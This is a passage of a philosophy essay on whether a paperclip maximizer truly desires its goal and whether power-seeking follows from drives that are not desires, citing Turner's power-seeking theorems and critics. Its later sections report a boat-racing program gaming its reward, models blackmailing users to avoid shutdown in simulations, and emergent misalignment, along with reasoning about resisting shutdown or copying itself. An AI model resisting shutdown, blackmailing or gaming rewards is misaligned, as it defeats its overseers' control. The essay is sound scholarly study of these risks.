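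| Reading | What desiring paperclips requires | Is the paperclip drive a desire? | What follows about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Believing that there is something good about them | No, unless the machine has that belief | Nothing. What it does isn't intentional action in Raz's sense, but it can do the same things |
| Appearance, if pursuit is enough | Pursuing them as if they were good | Yes | Nothing, since the machine counts as seeing good in paperclips |
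| Appearance, if something more is needed | Also feeling attracted to them, or having access to their goodness | No | Nothing, unless pursuit turns out to be impossible without the extra condition |
| Constitutive | Pursuing them as an end connected with the good of one's kind | Probably not | If it sees no good in paperclips and carries on, it isn't a rational agent |

### The dilemma and a way out of it

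The last column is so empty for a general reason. The machine's pattern of behaviour is everything it does and everything it would do if circumstances changed, including planning for years, hiding its plans and seizing the steel. Either a pattern like this is enough for a genuine desire or it isn't.

According to the guise of the good, we desire only what we see as good. If behaving as though it wants paperclips is enough for a machine to really want them, then it must see something good in them. If that isn't enough, the machine may behave this way without really wanting paperclips. In both cases, it seizes steel to make them.

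A defender can avoid this dilemma only by adding the premise that nothing could show the pattern without seeing good in its end. This is a claim about ability, and it doesn't follow from any definition of desire. Müller and Cannon give arguments that bear on it, as does Railton, but these arguments rest on the nature of intelligence and learning. The versions of the guise of the good that Tenenbaum surveys don't include this premise.

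Boyle and Lavin hold that the thesis is a necessary truth about a concept we can't do without, not just a report of how English speakers use the word "desire". But they deny that it is a law connecting two separate psychological states, and say that if it were, philosophers ought to give way to "experiments and controlled studies". A defender who wanted to use the thesis to predict what machines can do would have to give way to them too.

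Human behaviour gives the premise a little support. Tenenbaum notes that some defenders of the thesis allow exceptions, typically when a person has less than full control over what he is doing. Dave's kneeling lasted only a few seconds. If people who see no good in what they are doing only ever manage brief, uncontrolled acts, sustained effort may depend on seeing some good. But we can't tell from human cases alone whether seeing some good was necessary for the effort or just accompanied it, as with the people paid to make paperclips.

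Even if nothing could seize the steel without seeing good in paperclips, that wouldn't show that the machine is impossible, only that it would have to see good in paperclips. The defender also needs the premise that nobody could see good in paperclips for their own sake. Anscombe's work may seem to supply it. She said that we couldn't make sense of someone who wanted a saucer of mud and could say nothing about what was desirable in having it. Wanting a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for its own sake might seem just as hard to make sense of.

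But Anscombe allowed many things to count as an answer. She suggested that even Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good, values it for the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. If Satan can see good in evil, a machine could presumably see good in paperclips, perhaps because they are orderly or shiny.

If a machine sees paperclips as good, we might expect it to take an interest in some other things too, whereas a mere drive to make paperclips needn't extend to anything else. Tenenbaum remarks that if Satan were attracted to badness as such, he ought to be attracted at least a little to foul-tasting food and badly played music, and he doesn't seem to be. Similarly, anyone who sees good in paperclips sees it in some respect, and ought to have some interest in other things that are good in that respect. Someone who likes paperclips for being useful should also see the point of staplers.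 So if a machine cared about paperclips but nothing remotely like them, this would be some evidence that it had only a drive. But we would have little reason to prefer a machine that saw good in paperclips, since it might just want steel for staplers as well.

### Philosophers who reject the thesis

If the critics of the guise of the good are right, the denial that a paperclip maximizer really wants paperclips loses its main support. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people who are furious or jealous often simply want to do harm. His examples include someone whose day has gone so badly that he ruins the little he did accomplish. Boyle and Lavin reply that such people want to get even, and that getting even is a primitive form of justice, which is a good.

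They also think neither side can settle the matter by citing cases, because people describe the cases using the concepts in dispute. This seems right, and it applies equally to Quinn's radio man, whom defenders of the thesis like to cite.

David Velleman's objection is more useful here. He thinks I can want something without regarding it as good. If I want something, I regard it as "to be done", but that can mean either that it *should* happen or only that it *shall* happen if I get my way. Velleman thinks desire requires only the second, weaker sense. The factory system represents a world full of paperclips in this weaker sense, as what will come about if its plan works.

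Velleman places a different condition on action, that the agent must aim at self-understanding. Tenenbaum asks why, in that case, someone shouldn't give up a little self-understanding for a lot of money. The same question could apply to a machine that can give up a little self-understanding for a lot of paperclips.

Bernard Williams objected that it takes "an extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good. Calling something good implies that other people could recognise it as good, and calling it good only for me involves thinking of my longer-term interests. Many ordinary wants involve neither thought. Orsi defends Williams against several replies but claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to Williams's opponents.

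Williams also suggests that a life with only one desire might contain nothing the person values. A person could find all the value in her life in a single desire, but that desire would have to matter to her, which takes more than having it. On this view, we could say that the maximizer wants paperclips, and wants nothing else for its own sake, but that nothing matters to it. It would then lack values rather than desire. This keeps most of what seems right in denying that it really wants paperclips, since it would still be indifferent in an important sense.

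### Desire as a disposition to act

On the action-based theory of desire, the paperclip drive is a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. The factory system predicts that seizing the steel will produce the most paperclips, and it seizes the steel. If its predictions are right, this will tend to produce many paperclips. So it desires paperclips, and the radio man desires to have his radios on. Timothy Schroeder, who rejects the theory, calls it the standard one.

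Boyle and Lavin think that theories that explain action by desire are circular if they are meant to explain what intentional action is. Suppose you want to go to the shop and a gale blows you there. You haven't done what you wanted to do, because you wanted to get there by your own action. So we can't use desire to explain what action is if we need the idea of action to say what such desires are for.

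This is a serious difficulty for some human desires, but it hardly affects the maximizer's final goal. That goal is a world with as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. If a gale somehow assembled a billion paperclips, that would bring the maximizer closer to its goal.

A more common complaint is that the theory allows too many desires. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and he thinks that only attraction affects how well a person's life goes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning from its basic goals, but not when a habit or an addiction produces the action. By this test the maximizer is genuinely attracted to seizing the steel, because it worked out that this would produce the most paperclips. The test doesn't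 apply to the basic goal itself, which is what the denial is about.

### Whether use settles the question

Some philosophers think that once we know how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts a system's behaviour, there is nothing more to settle about whether it really has them. Dennett, who held this view for most of his career, called treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the intentional stance. We can predict the factory system this way, knowing only that it wants paperclips and thinks its chance of getting the steel is 30%. On this view, two people who agree about everything the machine will do, but disagree about whether it "really" wants paperclips, disagree only about how to use the word "wants".

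Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view and several others to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that researchers built in 2023 with a model much weaker than today's. The program records in English sentences what each villager has observed and what it wants.

One villager's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The villager went round the village inviting the others, asked them what they would like to do, and changed its plans accordingly. It would be very hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the villager has desires on nearly every leading theory. They say this includes theories on which a desire is an inner representation that causes behaviour, because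 the sentence about the party is such a representation. The main exceptions are theories on which a desire involves conscious experience, such as a disposition to feel pleasure.

If they are right, someone could presumably give a villager a desire for paperclips by changing one sentence in a file. A defender of the guise of the good will think this shows how little such "desires" amount to, but the sentence would still affect what the villager did all day.

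List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects to the idea that having desires is just a matter of how useful it is for others to ascribe them. He compares a system's capacities to gravity. We explain a great deal by assuming that there is gravity, and this is evidence that gravity is real, but it isn't what makes gravity real. Similarly, if we can explain a system well by ascribing goals to it, this is evidence that it has them.

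List defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states. To test whether a goal causes an action, he asks whether the system would not perform the action without the goal, and whether, with the goal, it would also perform the action in similar circumstances. The factory system passes this test. Without its paperclip goal, it would have no use for the world's steel. With the goal, it would still go after the steel if its chance of success were 25% instead of 30%.

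One objection is that talking as if the machine had goals may be useful without being true, since the machine is really only running an algorithm. List replies that we can describe the same thing at different levels. A human being is a biophysical system, but we couldn't explain why people vote as they do by listing which of their neurons fire. Having a description in terms of neurons doesn't make the description in terms of reasons false.

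This is a good reply to someone who thinks that the machine has no goals at all. But someone who thinks that it has a mere drive can accept everything List says, because a mere drive is also a real state that represents a target and causes behaviour. Bayes' rule shows why List's evidence doesn't help us choose. Let *D* be the hypothesis that the machine genuinely desires paperclips, *M* the hypothesis that it has only a mere drive towards them, and *B* the behaviour we observe. Then

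P(*D* | *B*) / P(*M* | *B*) = [P(*B* | *D*) / P(*B* | *M*)] × [P(*D*) / P(*M*)].

The last ratio is how much more likely we thought *D* was than *M* before we saw the machine's behaviour. If a machine with a mere drive would behave just as a machine with a desire would, the middle ratio is 1, and watching the machine won't help us tell which it is. We would need to see behaviour that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as an interest in staplers. If a mere drive couldn't produce a long plan to seize the steel, P(*B* | *M*) would be close to zero, and if we saw a machine carry out such a plan, we should conclude that it saw something good in paperclips.

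## Whether power-seeking follows from a drive that is not a desire

A machine that seized steel and guarded its off switch would be equally dangerous whether it acted from a desire or a mere drive. But it isn't obvious that a mere drive would lead it to do these things. Bostrom states instrumental convergence in terms of reasons. He says that an agent whose goal lies in the future has an instrumental reason to try to be around then. Many philosophers think that a reason to take a means comes from a reason to pursue the end. On this view, you have a reason to buy a train ticket only if you have some reason to make the journey.

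On Quinn's view, the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, so he has no reason to fetch a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf. If the paperclip maximizer is like him, it has no reason to make paperclips, and so no reason to seize steel or resist shutdown. Step 4 of the risk argument would not apply to it.

Anyone who shares Quinn's view of reasons should probably accept this conclusion. But it is about what the machine has reason to do, and the risk argument depends on a prediction of what it will do.

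### Convergence without reasons

We can restate instrumental convergence as a causal claim. Suppose a system, like the factory system, selects whichever action it predicts will produce the most of some outcome. If that action is guarding its off switch, the system will guard its off switch. Instrumental convergence is then the claim that the same few kinds of action increase the predicted amount for a very wide range of outcomes. There is a reason why the system guards the switch, but only in the sense of a cause, as there is a reason why a bridge collapsed.

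This is close to what Bostrom wanted from the convergence thesis. He offers it as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. The other two rely on knowing what goal its designers succeeded in giving it or whose mind it copies, and the thesis is for cases where we know neither. He also says he writes about intelligence rather than rationality because he wants to know "what different kinds of systems would do".

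The tax return example in his footnote on the word "drive" applies here too. Filing a return helps with almost any goal because it averts trouble, and people file because of what would happen if they didn't. Similarly, the maximizer needs no drive towards steel. Its only drive is towards paperclips, and it seeks steel because it predicts that steel will help it make them.

The restatement also avoids some disputes about what rationality requires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, a maximizer that let people rewrite its goal might not be making a mistake. Either way, the factory system wouldn't let them, because it expects the change to lead to fewer paperclips.

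*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the frightening conclusion. If a system selects actions by scoring their predicted outcomes, we can say that an action promotes its goal if it raises the score. That definition is enough to predict what the system will do, though not to establish what it ought to do. It doesn't show that the system's actions are dangerous, because that depends on which actions raise the score.

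### Counting outcomes

Suppose a system has to choose between two actions. One leads to a single outcome, A. The other allows it to choose later among B, C and D. We don't know what the system aims at, so we treat its scores for the four outcomes as random numbers, drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the system will choose the action that keeps B, C and D open with probability 3/4.

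Suppose A is the outcome in which people switch the system off, and the system could bring about *N* outcomes if it stayed on. The probability that it does better by staying on is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 90% for nine such outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

The argument does not assume that the system desires anything. The scores could express a person's considered view of what is good, or someone could have chosen them by rolling dice. The result is the same either way, as long as the system selects the action that leads to the highest score.

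The advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose later. If the second action led to B, C or D at random, the system would have to compare A's score with the average of the other three. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, such as one in which every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that average is as likely to be below A's score as above it. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that, in any single decision, if we know nothing about an agent's desires, they are as likely to favour one of two acts as the other, however different the consequences.

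### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it from state to state, and it collects a reward in each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most discounted reward possible.

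They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With three states, its power is 3/4.

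The theorems compare two positions an agent could be in. Suppose we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do from the first position matches something it could do from the second, which may also offer further options. Then, for most reward functions, the second position gives at least as much power. Moving there is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided that the agent can't get to the same states by some other action. "Most" means that if we reshuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the second position as favour the first. A switched-off agent has only one future, so almost any other position offers more options, and most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

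Turner and colleagues were responding to people who thought fear of power-seeking machines came from imagining them as human. They found that the tendency to seek power comes from how an agent's options are structured and requires no humanlike motive. Someone who denies that a paperclip maximizer really wants paperclips can accept all of this.

Power-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of power, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small world in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. If the rewards are random, the move towards more power is optimal only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

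Real systems don't act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that they can still tend to seek power. In its Pac-Man example, there is a ghost to the player's left and an apple and a cherry to the right. Suppose dying scores 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. These three scores can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Dying gets the 10 in two of them, so a player that maximises its score dies in two cases and survives in four.

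This tendency arises because changing the settings of the decision procedure can redirect it from one outcome to another, which Turner and Tadepalli call being retargetable. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to at least *n* different settings that lead to survival, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Even a procedure that ignores the scores and picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three. A "stubborn" procedure that always goes left isn't retargetable, and it dies whatever its settings.

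A player who picks at random doesn't desire the cherry, so these theorems don't require desire. But they also don't require anything we would be afraid of. The random player usually survives without trying to. When Turner and Tadepalli say that such procedures "tend to seek power", they are counting the settings that lead to each result. The danger in the paperclip story comes from a system that looks for ways to keep its options open, which is much more than the theorems require.

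### What random goals leave out

Two philosophers argue that such results give little support to the risk argument. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices she would likely make. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines both the theorems and the informal arguments.

Gallow and Thorstad agree that something can be useful for your goals without your being likely to pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the risk argument needs agents that would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently,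 not just some power, and most people don't want that much. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to a similar point about nations, which may seek power without obliterating their rivals because they put at least a modest value on the people in rival nations.

All these examples depend on the agent having other goals that weigh against power, which the paperclip maximizer, by definition, lacks. If we gave the factory system a second drive, such as one against injuring people, it too might leave the steel alone, even if it saw nothing good in people being uninjured. Its behavior depends on what its scores take into account. If anything, a system that saw no good in anything might lack some of the scruples that restrain Thorstad, and would need drives to replace them.

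Gallow finds that if Sia's desires were chosen at random, she would be more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or becoming smarter.

This is consistent with the probability of *N*/(*N* + 1), because that calculation showed a bias towards later choices, and we got a bias towards survival only by assuming that Sia had to survive to have them. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, but many begin with pulling the trigger, since she could stop after one round, two or more. So if her desires are random and she picks a whole plan in advance, she will probably pull the trigger.

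It also isn't clear that killing everyone would give Sia more choices, since other people force many decisions on us. And a bias toward having more choices may be slight. As Gallow says, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

Tarsney defends a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also shows that this claim may predict little. On his definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have got the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival almost always offers at least as much. If an increase in power widens the range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose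 the increase, and will even take a small risk to get it.

But real options often can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of the other three. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 to it and one worth 0, can expect 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which position most agents would choose until we know whether most agents are hard to please.

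Tarsney thinks this matters much less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find that attractive unless its prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a crowded world where nobody could hope for that much power, he thinks we might learn little from convergence. He also notes that gaining power, in his sense, doesn't always mean taking it from others. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would defer to anyone who made a suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He suspects this changes when people want different things and won't give way.

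Thorstad shows how much the theorems depend on how we describe the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. In the four-outcome example, if we split shutdown into nine kinds of sheep-counting and leave B, C and D as they were, the probability that the best outcome is in Dreamland is 9/12, or 3/4. By the reasoning that led us to expect the system to avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to enter Dreamland. It would also follow that we could make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we think that a clever agent would treat all the kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, then we can't infer much from counting states.

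He also questions whether reshuffling an agent's goals tells us anything about the agent we have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to be one. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reshuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with some capacity to learn values, and with imperfect but reasonably chosen training, could likewise prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity without this being a matter of luck.

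This seems right as a criticism of the step from "most goals" to "most trained systems". Engineers don't pick a system's goals at random, and both Gallow and Tarsney reason as if we knew nothing about those goals. But training could make power-seeking more likely as well as less. It might favour goals that reach far into the future, for example, because people want systems that finish long projects. So we have to find out which goals training produces. Even a modest probability of goals that lead to power-seeking would matter, since, as Tarsney says, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent had a tendency to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

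None of these criticisms depends on whether the goals are desires. Gallow wonders why an intelligent system should have desires at all, since we can only loosely describe most of our technology as having them, but he sets the question aside. In his proofs, Sia's desires are just a function that gives each possible world a number, and a drive that is not a desire could supply those numbers equally well.

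The criticisms also don't reassure us about the maximizer itself, because we already know its goal. Few paperclips get made after shutdown, whether we count shutdown as one state or nine. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a general argument of this kind in reply to Gallow. If a goal requires the system to keep running for some time, switching it off too early makes the goal less fully achieved. This argument requires no assumption about how goals are distributed. The paper concedes that it shows only an incentive to avoid shutdown. To predict what the system will do, we would also have to know how strong that incentive is compared with everything else that affects the system's score.

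### Drives to act and drives towards outcomes

The causal restatement covers only systems that select actions by their predicted outcomes, and a mere drive need not work that way. Taken literally, Quinn's man has a drive to switch on a radio when he gets the opportunity, not a drive to bring about any particular number of radios being on. He differs from a man with a drive towards there being as many radios on as possible, and from a man with a drive to switch on a radio as many times as possible in his life.

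| The drive | A guard will lock up a warehouse full of radios if he hears music now | Somebody plans to cut off the electricity tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on any radio he sees that is off | He switches on the radio beside him | He does nothing about it |
| Have as many radios on as possible | He waits until he can get into the warehouse | He tries to stop it |
| Switch on a radio as many times as possible | He waits too, and would switch radios off so that he could switch them on again | He tries to stop it |

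The first man's drive gives him little reason to seek power. A bigger house or a longer life might bring him more radios, but his drive doesn't lead him to seek either, because it doesn't involve comparing possible futures. He resembles Turner and Tadepalli's stubborn player, who always goes left. The other two men will gather power if they can plan well enough.

The third man's drive is about his own acts, but it is a drive towards an outcome because he treats those acts as a total to increase. So whether a drive is about an act or about something else doesn't by itself settle whether it is a drive towards an outcome. A good test is whether the agent would hold back from the act now in order to bring about more of it later.

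Philosophers who discuss the radio man haven't needed to settle how far ahead he plans, because they wanted to know whether his disposition gives him a reason. In Smithies and Weiss's version, he will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, so he already plans a little way ahead. Adding that he would also buy the building changes the example, but it doesn't make him see radios as good.

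Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has the final goal that there be as many paperclips as possible. That is a drive towards an outcome, even if the machine sees no good in the outcome. The claim that it has only a mere drive would be very reassuring if "mere drive" meant a drive to act, such as a drive to bend any piece of wire it came across into a paperclip. A machine with that drive might be a nuisance, but it wouldn't plan to seize the world's steel.

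Genuine desires can also take either form. Someone may see good in keeping her promises, and still refuse to break one today in order to keep five next year. Her desire is about keeping the promise in front of her, so it gives her little reason to gather power. Someone else may see good in as many promises as possible being kept, and might want to run the country to bring this about. We have more to fear from the second person, although both desires are genuine.

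A program that scores whole futures by how many radios are turned on in them already takes distant radios into account, even if it doesn't see radios as good. Someone who denies that power-seeking follows from a drive that is not a desire might object that a person would care about radios he has never seen only if he saw radios as good. This is plausible for people, since it's hard to imagine somebody caring about a distant radio for no reason.

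Drives to act could even help restrain an AI. Tarsney mentions that an agent might have an aversion to power-seeking itself, and so refrain from it even when it would lead to a better outcome. He says that if we knew nothing about the agent, we should think an attraction to power-seeking equally likely. Engineers who could choose would presumably choose the aversion. Gallow similarly allows that a machine that desires to calculate π might prefer not to take time off from calculating to use our atoms. In both cases the system's dispositions restrain it, and it needn't regard the act it avoids as bad.

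A drive towards an outcome isn't always dangerous either. It leads to power-seeking only if the system is also concerned with outcomes that distant events can affect, has a long horizon, and models itself as a means to those outcomes. None of these conditions requires the system to see anything good in what it pursues.

Suppose that the factory system's score covers only the paperclips in one room. Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about a small region of space could still have reason to collect resources from everywhere else, either to defend the region or to build computers that work out how to use the space better. So the score doesn't have to cover distant things to give the system a reason to acquire them, as long as they can affect the score.

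The horizon matters because power takes time to become useful. Turner and colleagues note that when γ is 0, so that only the next reward counts, having more options later doesn't affect which move is best. If the factory system counted only the paperclips made before midnight, it would gain nothing from a month-long plan to seize steel, though it might still resist being switched off at noon. Gallow gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its intelligence or collect resources would only delay the milk.

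An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep acting after it has met that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will continue. A deadline would limit the agent better than a small number would. If its goal is that there be 32 paperclips at noon, nothing it does after noon can affect whether the goal is met.

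Finally, the system must represent that its own operation affects the outcome. AlphaGo lacks this ability, as does a machine that only bends wire. But a system with this ability may not protect itself the way an animal does. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself or move to another computer, so keeping one particular machine running may matter little to it. The expected number of paperclips rises if any system with the same goal carries on. A maximizer might therefore let us switch it off if it had already left a copy running elsewhere.

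## What existing AI systems show

If a system had to see some good in an end to pursue it flexibly, then systems that saw no good in anything should break down at some point, and we can look for that point in existing AI systems. These systems are also relevant to Railton's question of whether a system that becomes generally capable tends to learn decent values along with its abilities.

### Programs that chase pointless scores

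In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the program for points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it went round in circles, timing each circle to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It still scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

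This is one of the loopholes Dung has in mind, and it is about as clear an example of a mere drive as we could find. The program learned only from the game, so it had never come across an opinion about whether points were worth having. If we said that it saw good in hitting targets, we would have to say the same of almost any process that improves a score.

But the program was useless outside its game. Someone who thinks that general intelligence requires evaluative grasp can accept the boat example, since a system that never has to work out what matters in a new situation might not need that grasp. The example shows that a system can be very skilled without evaluative grasp, at least when the skill is narrow.

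*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) explains why a better example is hard to find. Game-playing programs may adapt to achieve their goals, but only in limited environments. Language models cope with a much wider range of situations, but they may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Ward would be more inclined to call a system an agent if it adapted robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals, and he finds the evidence about current language models mixed. A paperclip maximizer would have to handle as wide a range of situations as a language model while pursuing its goal as consistently as the boat program.

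### How steadily language models pursue a goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. A model might fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard, and a simple success rate can't tell us which. So they first tested each model on the parts of a task, and used the results to work out how well it could do on the whole. They then defined

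goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model would reach 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skill. If it actually reaches 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

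"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The models could measure a block's height as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error. They took many measurements when estimating a block's height was the whole task. When it was the first step in building something, every model took significantly fewer, and most then built worse towers than they could have. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

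The results give little support to the idea that the models were half-hearted because they didn't care about towers, or that an indifferent system always cuts corners on long tasks. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using their abilities fully, and there is no reason to think they saw more good in towers than the others did. Developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and these aims would compete with the goal in the prompt, which was the only goal Everitt and colleagues tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their half-heartedness is little evidence of what later training can produce.

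A more recent experiment found that a language model consistently pursued its goal but sometimes also went after an object it didn't need. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model find its way to a goal square in a simple maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of the steps that took it off the best route moved it towards the key.

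The pull towards the key is a little like the radio man's disposition. The model had nothing to gain from the key but went for it when it was there, perhaps because it had learned from human writing that keys in games are worth having. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key.

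Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could recover plans several steps long and a rough map of the maze that included the positions of the model and the goal. They argue that we can't determine an agent's goals from its behaviour alone, because an agent may fail through lack of ability, or behave well because this serves some other goal. Examining internal activity helps with this, but we would expect to find the goal marked on the map whether the model had a desire or a mere drive.

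### Whether stated preferences form a system of values

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models' preferences without giving them a goal, by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. A model's preferences are coherent if a single scale of value can account for its choices. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The paper reports that language models have coherent value systems that emerge without anybody designing them and do more than repeat biases in their training data. It also found that larger models had more coherent preferences.

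If this is right, it is evidence against the idea that language models have no ends of their own. It would also suggest that ability is linked to having settled values. But this differs from Railton's link, because a model can become more capable and more coherent while its values get worse, since consistent preferences may include a preference for cruelty.

Critics doubt that the answers reveal settled values. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested language models on cultural values and found that the models' expressed preferences changed with the format of the question. We would doubt that a person had a firm view if reordering the options changed their choice. The researchers also found that a model's answers about some values were a poor guide to its answers about others.

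Models' behavior in tests can be just as sensitive to wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry would blackmail a user in simulations to avoid being shut down, which looks like the self-protection that instrumental convergence predicts. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed one instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Other researchers found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

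Some of what looked like a drive to survive therefore came from the prompt. The 18% still needs explaining, but we can't assume that it comes from a lasting disposition of the model. A model whose aims changed with each prompt would have no lasting drive or desire, though it might do a good deal of harm while following a particular prompt.

### Changing a model's values

One way to test whether values and abilities are linked is to change one and see what happens to the other. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues did something close to this by accident. They took GPT-4o, a capable model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions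 by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This training didn't have the broad effect. So the flawed code alone wasn't responsible, and it seems to have mattered that supplying it secretly harmed the user.

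This supports part of what Railton says. A model's sense of how to treat a programmer seems to be connected with its sense of how to treat people in general. If its values were a list of separate rules, training it to break one would not affect the others. The connection also gives some reason for hope, since training a model to be decent in a few respects might make it more decent in others.

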